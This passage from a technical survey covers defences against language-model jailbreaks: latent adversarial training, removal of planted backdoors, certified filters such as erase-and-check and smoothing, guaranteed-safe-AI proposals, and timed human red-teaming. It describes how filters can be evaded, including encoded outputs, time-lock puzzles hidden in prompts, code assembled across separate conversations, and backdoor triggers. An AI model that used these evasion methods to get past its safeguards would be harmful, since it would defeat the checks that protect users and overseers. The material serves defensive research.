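| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, before | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |

The models were trained only on perturbed vectors, not on any of these attacks, so the fall from 75% to 5% shows impressive transfer. The perturbations were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same loss but without perturbations, the success rate of optimised strings fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request. Training with one gradient step instead of ten still reduced it by 62.5 points. The perturbation apparently doesn't have to come close to the worst point in the ball for training to help.

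Results against rewritten prompts were much less consistent. After training, Mistral resisted the other attacks well but still failed on 77.5% of requests when a language model rewrote the prompt. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini, but that result comes from 40 requests. If those requests were a random sample, the true success rate could still be about 7%.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran an attack that its inventors call adaptive. It broke Phi-3-mini on every request before this training and on none afterwards. But they ran it with the commands its inventors had published and did not adapt it to the new defence. An attack that can move the embeddings without limit still broke every model they trained.

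The models also became less useful. CAT training lowered scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversation out of ten, from 7.28 to 5.51 for Zephyr and from 8.14 to 7.39 for Phi-3-mini. Zephyr trained with R2D2 scored 5.74 and answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Zephyr trained with CAT.

### Perturbing the inner layers

Another reason to attack deeper layers is that their vectors can represent something about the meaning of the text so far, whereas an embedding represents one token. Many different prompts might therefore cause the same kind of change in these vectors, and training against that change could protect against all of them.

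Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this with untargeted attacks. Their attacker makes the desired output less likely, as in the formula for the ball, without targeting a particular bad output. A developer can therefore use the method without knowing what the failure looks like. For comparison, they trained models on perturbed inputs or embeddings and on random perturbations of the inner layer.

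They used an image classifier, a classifier for text that describes injuries, and Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. They perturbed layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in the chat model. Each value of ε gives a different balance between ordinary performance and robustness, so they varied ε between runs and compared the best balances each method achieved.

For images, latent training was clearly better than perturbing the input. Casper and colleagues tested 18 kinds of attack held out of training and measured the area under the curve of robustness against ordinary accuracy. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than input perturbations did. In most runs, training with input perturbations made the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks. For the injury classifier, latent training's advantage over perturbing embeddings was only about 1%.

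The chat-model results were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors that each made the model produce a nonsense sentence after a keyword, then fine-tuned the model on good text without the keywords. Latent training removed the same backdoors better than embedding training on one set of good text and worse on another. Every method, including random perturbation, strengthened a backdoor under some settings, similar to the result in *Sleeper Agents*. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

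One likely reason for the mixed results is that an untargeted attack searches for any perturbation that makes good text less likely, and many such perturbations have nothing to do with the backdoor's keyword.

### Aiming at a particular failure

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker a target. For each harmful request, it looks for a perturbation that makes a harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely:

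> attacker minimises: −log π(y⁻|h + δ) − log(1 − π(y⁺|h + δ))
>
> model minimises: −log π(y⁺|h + δ) − log(1 − π(y⁻|h + δ)) + a term for ordinary prompts

The attacker perturbs several layers at once, each with its own limit on the length of the perturbation. For jailbreaks, the perturbed layers were 8, 16, 24 and 30. The attacker may change only the vectors at prompt positions. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limits by trying different values, not by measuring how far real jailbreaks move the vectors.

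The ordinary term trained Llama 2 on good replies to harmless prompts. For Llama 3, it instead trained the model to keep its original word probabilities on such replies, which generally preserved its abilities better.

The log(1 − π(y⁻)) term has almost no effect once the harmful reply is very unlikely, so it needs no cut-off. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried the same term but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues made it work with different data and settings, but they report that latent training is hard to tune and sensitive to the data, layers and perturbation size.

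For jailbreaks, they combined latent attacks with embedding attacks of the kind Xhonneux and colleagues had introduced, and added both to ordinary refusal training. These are the attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, as judged by a language model:

| Attack | Before | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that a language model rewrites repeatedly | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
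| Replies that the attacker begins for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised strings, older method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Optimised strings, newer method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Long lists of examples plus an optimised string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to rewritten prompts, while the combined method cut their success to about a third of the original rate. Resistance also improved when the attacker wrote the start of the model's reply, even though the attacker could change only the prompt during training. The model lost little usefulness by these measures. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

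The Llama 3 experiment didn't include training against embedding attacks alone, so it can't show how much the latent attacks added. Sheshadri and colleagues made that comparison on Llama 2. Training against embedding attacks alone had already brought every attack's success rate below 5%, which left little room for improvement, and adding latent attacks did somewhat better on average. Both versions took about nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, whereas R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as many. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combined method.

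These defences looked weaker under a different judge. For Llama 2 trained against embedding attacks, rewritten prompts succeeded 3.0% of the time by the first judge's scoring, down from 17.7% before training. A second judge, which counted more attacks as successful, put the rate at 17.7%, down from 39.0%. The methods ranked much the same under both judges, but by the second judge's scoring, training removed only about half of the failures. Sheshadri and colleagues also got past the safeguards of their own Llama 3 model by hand, by asking about a weapon's history and then about making one.

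Giving the attacker a target helped. In a further test on Llama 3, training with untargeted latent attacks gave similar protection to training with targeted ones against several attacks, but much less against optimised strings and attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Untargeted training also did less damage to the model's general abilities.

### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

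The same method did well against backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a keyword that switched off refusal of harmful requests. They used direct preference optimisation to train the models to prefer harmless replies, with and without latent attacks on layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A reward model then scored the models' replies to prompts containing the keyword, giving safer replies higher scores.

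On one model, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after preference training alone, and 2.7 with the latent attacks. On the least successful of the five models, it rose from −4.6 to zero. Adding latent attacks lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone. Preference training without latent attacks still largely failed when the researchers added approximate keywords that a red team had reconstructed.

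This is good evidence that an attacker can find a backdoor's effect inside the model without finding its trigger, much as relaxed adversarial training requires. But the developer must know roughly what effect to target. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on harmful text, which is also what the backdoors made the models produce. A developer who doesn't know whether a hidden behaviour is insecure code, a political slant or something else has no obvious target to give the attacker. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on the models from that experiment.

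Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge from models (unlearning). The attacker perturbed the vectors to help the model predict the text it was supposed to forget, and training made the model fail anyway. In a test on the Harry Potter books, another language model scored how much knowledge of the books showed in Llama 2's text when the prompt included a summary of them. The score fell from 0.575 to 0.116 with ordinary unlearning and to 0.039 with latent attacks, but MMLU accuracy was also lower with latent attacks, at 43.9% compared with 45.6% for ordinary unlearning.

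The other test used the Zephyr model and concerned biology and computer security knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Before unlearning, Zephyr answered 62.5% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. One unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and latent attacks lowered it further to 26.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Sheshadri and colleagues restored much of the unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forbidden text. The model that had dropped to 26.9% recovered to 55.4%. Averaged over methods and subjects, the fine-tuning restored about 75% of the lost performance in models trained without latent attacks and 60% in models trained with them. A model can therefore fail a knowledge test almost completely while most of the knowledge remains easy to recover. This fine-tuning required access to the weights,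 so the result matters most for open models.

### What lies inside the ball

The argument for training on regions holds only if the region contains the vectors of every real prompt. The balls in these experiments are far from containing them all.

With ε = 0.05, an attacker can move each token's embedding by up to 5% of the average embedding length. Unrelated vectors in a space of many dimensions are roughly at right angles, and two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, or 28 times the limit. One token can lie within another's ball only if their embeddings point in almost exactly the same direction, so most balls around a prompt probably contain no other prompt. Even with ε = 0.3, the largest value in the paper, the distance between perpendicular embeddings is nearly five times the limit.

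Another problem is that the ball excludes any prompt of a different length. A 20-token prompt has 20 vectors at each layer, and perturbing them always yields 20 vectors, so a jailbreak that appends even one token lies outside the ball for any value of ε. Optimised strings and readable jailbreaks, two of the attacks that CAT defended against best, normally make the prompt longer.

The ball therefore did not contain the attacks that the models learned to resist, so the containment argument cannot explain the results. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that training on perturbed vectors removes some of the internal mechanisms that produce the bad behaviour, which would help wherever the behaviour might occur. They say that their results support this but don't confirm it, and the quick return of unlearned knowledge suggests that many of the mechanisms survive.

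Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to optimised strings. If this held generally, developers could run the embedding attack, which takes less compute, to estimate how well optimised strings would do. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points, all presumably versions of the same small model. The correlation also doesn't cover rewritten prompts, which the results on Mistral show can behave very differently.

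Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that some models refused blunt commands but accepted the same request when it began "Could you please". To test this, they rewrote the harmful requests politely. CAT reduced the success rate of these polite requests on Mistral from 42.5% to 15%, but on Gemma trained with CAPO it rose from 5% to 10%, a difference of two requests out of 40. They also found that the judge had missed some harmful answers.

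A larger ball would contain more prompts, but also more vectors that no prompt produces. Casper and colleagues think these extra vectors could help because they may stand in for failures that developers have not found. They still kept the attacker from moving any number in a vector outside the range found in the same batch of training text, so that it would stay out of irrelevant parts of the space.

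A larger ball can also include harmless requests. If the ball around a request for help with killing a person contained the vectors of a question about killing a computer process, training would teach the model to refuse a question it should answer. The ball must therefore be small enough to exclude the nearest harmless prompt, but some jailbreaks may lie farther away than that prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues found that usefulness fell as ε grew, and at the extreme they got a very robust model that had lost all its measured ability.

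### Reshaping the region

A ball extends equally far in every direction, but the vectors inside a language model vary far more in some directions than in others. A short move in a direction where they hardly vary may lead to a state that no prompt produces, while a much longer move in another direction may lead to an ordinary one. A region stretched to match this variation might contain more vectors from real prompts for the same amount of space that no prompt reaches.

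Casper and colleagues tried scaling the limit for each number in the vectors by how much it varied, and found no clear difference from the plain ball. In one of their Harry Potter experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues measured how the vectors differed between the original books and versions rewritten with generic names and details, then stretched the region along those differences. The model kept more of its general ability but forgot less about Harry Potter. They also changed how much of the network they trained, so the new shape may not have caused either effect.

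Another option is to combine vector attacks with text attacks. R2D2's optimised strings are real prompts, so a ball around each would at least be centred on a real attack. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to combine R2D2 with latent attacks, but training became unstable, and they left this for later work.

Even with mixing, the model would still need to generalise. If every repair made a whole ball permanently safe, the loop would eventually run out of new counterexamples, as with the one-weight network, but it could take too many repairs to be practical. The inner vectors of a 7-billion-parameter model typically have 4,096 numbers. For a single token, covering a ball in 4,096 dimensions with balls a twentieth as wide takes at least 20^4,096 of them, or more than 10^5,300.

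### How to measure coverage

Researchers could learn much more about coverage than these studies report. They would need working jailbreaks of kinds excluded from training, such as long conversations, polite requests and text in other languages. They would run each one through the model and record its vectors at the layers where training had applied perturbations. They would first report the share of jailbreaks whose vectors fall inside the trained region.

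To include prompts of different lengths, the region would need a definition that doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It might limit every vector at a given layer, regardless of its position in the prompt. Comparing only the last vector of each prompt would be easier but wouldn't be enough, because later layers also use the vectors of earlier tokens.

The second figure would be the attack success rate inside the region and outside it. If attacks almost never worked inside and often worked outside, training against the region would be working as intended, and developers would know where to extend the region. If attacks failed equally often in both, the protection would have some other cause, and developers could infer little from the region's size about which attacks the model can resist. Researchers would have to repeat both measurements after each round of training, since training changes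 the early layers and so moves the vectors that each prompt produces.

They could also start from the perturbed vectors used in training and search for real prompts that produce vectors close to them. A high success rate would show that training had concentrated on states that users can reach. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because the search might miss prompts that exist.

Even if every jailbreak in the collection fell inside the region, a new one might fall outside it. So a sample of prompts can reveal that a region is too small, but showing that it is large enough requires a bound that holds for all prompts.

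## The case for requiring a sound checker, and what such checkers can cover

Some researchers think developers should have to supply such a bound before they release a system that could do great harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for this in detail in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that an attacker may be better than the red team at finding dangerous inputs. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

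Testing also assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will receive later. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, we can estimate its failure rate, but the estimate may stop holding if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A deceptive model that can recognise a test would also break the assumption.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky AI systems to have to show that the systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade, and they credit the improvement to a better theory of engineering. Max Tegmark, a co-author, says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds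 should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, needs a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The aircraft networks needed no world model because their specification concerned only their inputs and outputs. A specification that rules out harmful advice does need one, because whether advice harms someone depends on what happens after the language model gives it.

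The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and specifications from 0 to 7, and a typical automated red-team-and-retrain cycle falls well short on both scales. Automated red teaming is a level 4 verifier, and a search that also uses the model's internal states is level 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the input space the search has left uncovered. A written policy that a language model interprets is a level 2 specification.

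A proof's guarantee also depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved the system safe in the model for n steps, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

### Objections and replies

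Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers verified that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

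He also doubts that anyone can build good enough world models. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be vague as long as everything it claims is true. For example, one could guarantee that no approved virus can infect people by rejecting every virus that has, or might have, a protein that helps it enter human cells. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe adds in a comment on Dickson's post that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

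This reply works only if the vague model still permits something useful. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls that prospect "risible" and says that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no need to monitor the system afterwards. The point about monitoring is weak because the guarantee holds only relative to a world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. It is harder to answer the question, raised in another comment on the same post, of how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology.

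In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. He says a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then show that the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also don't require a proof about the weights. A verifier can instead check each output before it is used, for example by proving that a program the model has translated does the same thing as the original.

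The two sides disagree less about conversational language models than they seem to. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but does not consider it promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. Researchers' certificates for language models therefore prove much narrower properties.

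### Bounds through a small transformer

The most direct way to replace a falsifier with a sound checker is to compute what a network can output over a whole region of inputs. Researchers have done this for small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents the first such algorithm and applies it to sentiment analysis, the task of labeling a text as positive or negative.

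The simplest version replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2. Its highest possible value is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1, and its lowest is 2 × 0 − 3 × 2 = −6. The next layer takes the range from −6 to −1 as its input, and so on to the output. For a text whose correct label is y, the certificate is:

> score_y(h + δ) − score_z(h + δ) > 0 for every other label z and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

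Here h is the text's embeddings. Adversarial training on embeddings uses the same kind of ball. Gradient ascent could only find bad points in the ball, but this calculation covers every point in it. In an example from *Faith* (2022), the probability of "positive" is at least 0.40 throughout the region and that of "negative" is at most 0.39, so no input in the region changes the label.

The region can also be a set of word substitutions. If each of ten words in a sentence has four permitted substitutes, there are 5^10 possible sentences, or nearly ten million. A checker can enclose the embeddings of all the word choices in one region and bound the network's output over it, instead of running the network on each sentence.

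However, ranges can be much too wide. If a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width grows from layer to layer, until the checker can no longer certify even a safe network. Shi and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds than plain ranges give. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes their method as calculating linear bounds for every operation, which keeps track of some of the dependencies between quantities.

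Transformers are especially hard to verify because attention, the operation that lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens, multiplies quantities that all depend on the uncertain input. Researchers are still working on this problem, as in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026). Verification is also slow. According to *Faith*, it usually takes seconds, while an ordinary run of the network takes milliseconds.

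Even a perfect bound would prove only that the label stays the same within a region around one particular text. The label could still be wrong, and the bound wouldn't apply to texts outside that region. For a chatbot, a guarantee about the first word of a refusal wouldn't cover the rest of the reply.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoid following the calculations inside a network. They start with an ordinary filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe, and build a procedure around it that added text can't fool, up to a chosen length d. Against text added at the end of a prompt, the procedure works as follows:

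1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Then erase the last two tokens, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a plain request for help with a burglary as harmful, but lets it through when an attacker adds 15 tokens of gibberish. With d = 20, the procedure also tries erasing exactly 15 tokens, which leaves the original request, and the filter flags it. The attacker's choice of tokens doesn't matter, because the procedure removes them all.

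For a filter that sometimes answers at random, the guarantee takes the form of an average over a collection of harmful prompts P:

> average detection of P + α by erase-and-check ≥ average detection of P by the filter, for every added text α of at most d tokens

Developers can therefore compute the certified detection rate without any attacks, by measuring the filter on plain harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for a filter that used Llama 2, and 100% on 120 test prompts for DistilBERT, a smaller classifier that they had fine-tuned for the task.

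If the attacker can put the added text elsewhere, the procedure has to try more erasures. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including the attacker's, the number of times the filter must run is:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 1.3 billion | About 7 × 10^20 |

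For a prompt of n tokens, the computation required grows in proportion to d for text at the end, nd for one block, (nd)^k for k blocks, and n^d for scattered tokens. On the study's test prompts, which were evidently much shorter than 100 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds to cover one block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

Each extra run of the filter is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If every run had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, 1,811 runs would flag 84% of harmless prompts. Real errors aren't independent, though. The DistilBERT filter, which was also trained on shortened versions of safe prompts, still accepted over 98% of safe prompts when the procedure covered one block of up to 30 tokens. The Llama 2 version became less accurate as the number of runs grew.

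Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. This was faster and caught more than 90% of the attacks they tested, but it gave up the guarantee, because it might skip the one version that reveals the request.

The certificate covers an attacker who leaves the harmful request intact and adds a limited amount of text, but not one who rewords the request, puts it in Base64 or spreads it over several turns. It also doesn't show that the filter recognises every plain harmful request. The figures of 92% and 100% come from a test set, so the guarantee still depends partly on measurement.

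### Randomised smoothing

Erase-and-check doesn't cover attacks that replace words in the request. Randomised smoothing can cover them if the number of replacements is small. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes the majority answer.

In one version, each copy shows the model only k of the prompt's n tokens, chosen at random. Suppose the model would refuse a fraction p of these copies if nobody had tampered with the prompt. An attacker now replaces r tokens. Copies that show none of the replaced tokens look exactly as they would have without the attack, so the attack can affect at most this share of the copies:

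> Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. If p − Δ is more than one half, the majority still refuses, whatever the new tokens are. If there are 100 tokens and each copy shows ten of them, replacing three tokens gives Δ = 0.27, so p must exceed 0.77. Replacing six gives Δ = 0.48, so p must exceed 0.98. Replacing seven makes Δ more than one half, and no value of p is high enough. Systems usually estimate p from a sample of copies, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

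Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this kind of argument to Llama 3. They keep the structural part of the prompt fixed and hide tokens only in the part an attacker could change. They also fine-tune the model to handle prompts full of gaps, which it otherwise has trouble understanding. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. The drop in attack success was measured in tests and is separate from the certificate, which covers only prompts within a limited number of changed tokens.

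Other smoothing certificates depend on assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM changes characters at random, and its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. It instead assumes that an attack with at least k changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and bases its bounds on data from two known kinds of attack. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee may not hold for a new attack that tolerates character changes better.

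*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, and its own defence can protect models whose weights are secret. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses multi-turn conversations.

Smoothing has been applied to Llama 3, which is far larger than the sentiment classifiers that bound propagation has covered, but the two methods don't verify a network in the same sense. Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it can be applied to a model of any size, and a larger model only increases the compute each query needs. Its guarantee also concerns a majority vote after a few token changes, whereas bound propagation's concerns every point in a ball of embeddings.

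### Three separate obstacles

Network size is an obstacle mainly for methods that follow the network's internal calculations. Better bounds and faster computers make it less of an obstacle, and black-box methods avoid it.

A checker also has to cover a very large set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible additions of 20 tokens, and erase-and-check covers all of them with 21 runs of a filter. This works because the set has a simple structure, which lets the procedure undo the additions. Nobody knows a comparable structure for the set of all prompts, which includes every rewording of every request.

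The remaining obstacle is that nobody has formally defined "harmful". Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a rule against harmful advice is hard to write down because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the model believes to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but it would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

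Even a verifier that could check the largest language model on every prompt in a second would still need a satisfaction function f_Sat. The obvious candidate is another network that classifies replies as acceptable or unacceptable. The repair loop could then end with a proof that this network accepts every reply, including any harmful ones it misclassifies.

### Arguments that no filter can judge meaning

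Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters can't reliably recognise harmful text even if everyone agrees on what counts as harmful. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permitted. A filter that must recognise all malicious code faces this problem. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point out that detecting malware is difficult in practice too.

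Their main theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its output with any reversible code the user describes, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the user knows must either permit every text or forbid every text.

Suppose the model outputs a cake recipe. For any forbidden text, some reversible code turns that text into this recipe. The user may have asked the model to use that code and may know how to reverse it, so the filter must forbid the recipe. The same reasoning applies to every other harmless text.

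The theorem's requirement is strict, since the filter must forbid anything that could carry a forbidden message under some encoding, however unlikely. A filter that also reads the prompt might see the user's instructions for the encoding. Glukhov and colleagues reply that those instructions can be a program, and that in general the only way to learn what a program does is to run it. They also describe a way around filters that needs no encoding, in which a user asks for harmless pieces of a malicious program in separate conversations and then assembles them. Even a filter that judged each reply perfectly would not prevent that harm.

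Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography instead. Their main result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The language model takes the time to solve the puzzle, then follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

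The theorem is that some language models can't be protected by any such filter, provided that time-lock puzzles exist and innocent prompts vary enough to hide one. Ball and colleagues prove it by building such a model, whose behaviour they admit may be contrived. In variants where the attacker shares a secret key with the model, or uses a public key associated with it, the result extends to any filter that runs in a practical amount of time (polynomial time).

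They also prove that for any model, there is another whose outputs look the same to every efficient filter but count as harmful by some standard that the filter has no access to. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They further show that a filter that edits prompts fails if the hidden message can survive the edits.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, which don't show that an existing chatbot contains a puzzle solver or shares a key with anyone. They defend the conclusion by arguing that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments also show that training can give a model a secret trigger. Still, a filter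 can work well on the models people use even if no filter works on every possible model.

### Checking actions by program

A developer can avoid judging meaning by checking what a model does with its tools. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety may be easier to specify for a whole system than for the network inside it. For example, engineers can state what a self-driving car must not do, even though nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, using access controls and, in the strictest case, allowing only outputs approved in advance.

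Consider the assistant that reads a mailbox and might follow an instruction planted in an email. A small program can stand between the model and the mail server and apply this rule:

> send(recipient, text) goes ahead only if the recipient is in A

A is a list of addresses that the user approved before the model read any messages. The rule has an exact meaning, and the program that enforces it is only a few lines of ordinary code, so engineers can verify it. If the model has no other way to send data and can't change the list, no email will go to an address outside A, whatever the prompt contains and however the developers retrain the model.

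Some proposed applications of guaranteed safe AI are of this type, such as DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make listed pathogens. Work on software security also has some support among people who doubt the larger programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the British research agency ARIA announced that its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple then directed, would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its mathematical tools instead. The programme now aims to demonstrate those tools in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

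The mailbox rule leaves a lot unchecked. The assistant can still send a private file to the wrong person on the list, write something defamatory in an allowed email, or give its user a false summary. If it can also search the web, it might put private data in a search query, so the developers need a rule for every tool and for combinations of tools. Users will also want to write to new people. The program can ask them to confirm each new address, but then the protection depends on whether they read the question.

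A checker can also miss a message hidden in a permitted output. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the model's solution is the only correct one. The model can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for some engineering problems, but not for writing an email, which has no single correct wording.

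Rules also become harder to state as the tools become more powerful. "This agent may not use the network" is exact, and a program can enforce it. "This agent may not run harmful code" is harder to enforce because we have no formal definition of harm, and even if we defined it by what code does, Rice's theorem implies that no program could correctly decide for all code whether it is harmful. Such checks don't help with a chatbot that has no tools, because it can only reply.

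## Whether new failures keep appearing

Nobody can yet certify how a chatbot will reply, so developers have to judge the cycle of red-teaming and retraining by what their searches find. Its defenders expect each round to make failures harder to find. Critics expect the searches to keep finding them, and both could be right, because failures might become harder to find without ever running out.

Failures could run out after enough rounds, so that no search finds any, and the cycle would end much as counterexample-guided repair does. They could also persist but take more hours, computing power or attempts to find, which is all that OpenAI's flywheel requires. Or they could persist and remain just as easy to find, in which case developers would be repairing individual prompts to no lasting effect.

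### Fixed tests and fresh searches

Developers often report that the attack success rate has fallen on a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team finds 500 prompts that break a model. The developers fine-tune the model on 250 of them and test it on the rest, where the success rate falls from 100% to 4%. The model has learned something about prompts of this kind. But the red team chose all 500 to break the old model, and nobody has yet tried to break the new one, so the developers can't tell from the 4% whether finding another 500 would take an afternoon or a year.

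The one-weight network θ − x is an extreme case. On a test set of its first three counterexamples, its failure rate would have dropped from 100% to zero, while 70% of all inputs still failed.

In a fresh search, attackers test the repaired model itself and adjust their approach based on its replies. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, finding a failure takes an average of 1/p attempts, so a fall in p from 10% to 1% raises the average from 10 attempts to 100.

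A new search can also find fewer failures because the attackers got bored, had less time than in the previous round, or kept trying tricks the model had already learned to resist. The drop is then weak evidence about how well other attackers would do, so a good study needs to hold the attackers' skill and effort steady.

### Rounds against human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how many minutes it took to find a failure. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a filter had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters, first trained on about 166,000 labeled extracts, mostly harmless, from fan fiction and a model's continuations of it.

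Three rounds of attack and retraining followed. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter did not flag. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, and the researchers kept those the filter still did not flag. In the third, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues then timed contractors as they attacked the original filter and the final one.

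| Average time to find a failure | Original filter | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time in both cases, though the 44 minutes is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67. The tool offset much of that increase. A contractor with the tool needed only six minutes longer to beat the final filter than a contractor without it had needed to beat the original. A developer who measures how long attacks take with one generation of attackers may therefore overestimate how long the next will need.

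A fixed test did not show the improvement. The original and final filters each let through two of the 2,447 injuries in a set of about 100,000 ordinary extracts. A test can therefore fail to show a real gain if it uses ordinary text, or exaggerate one if it uses old attacks.

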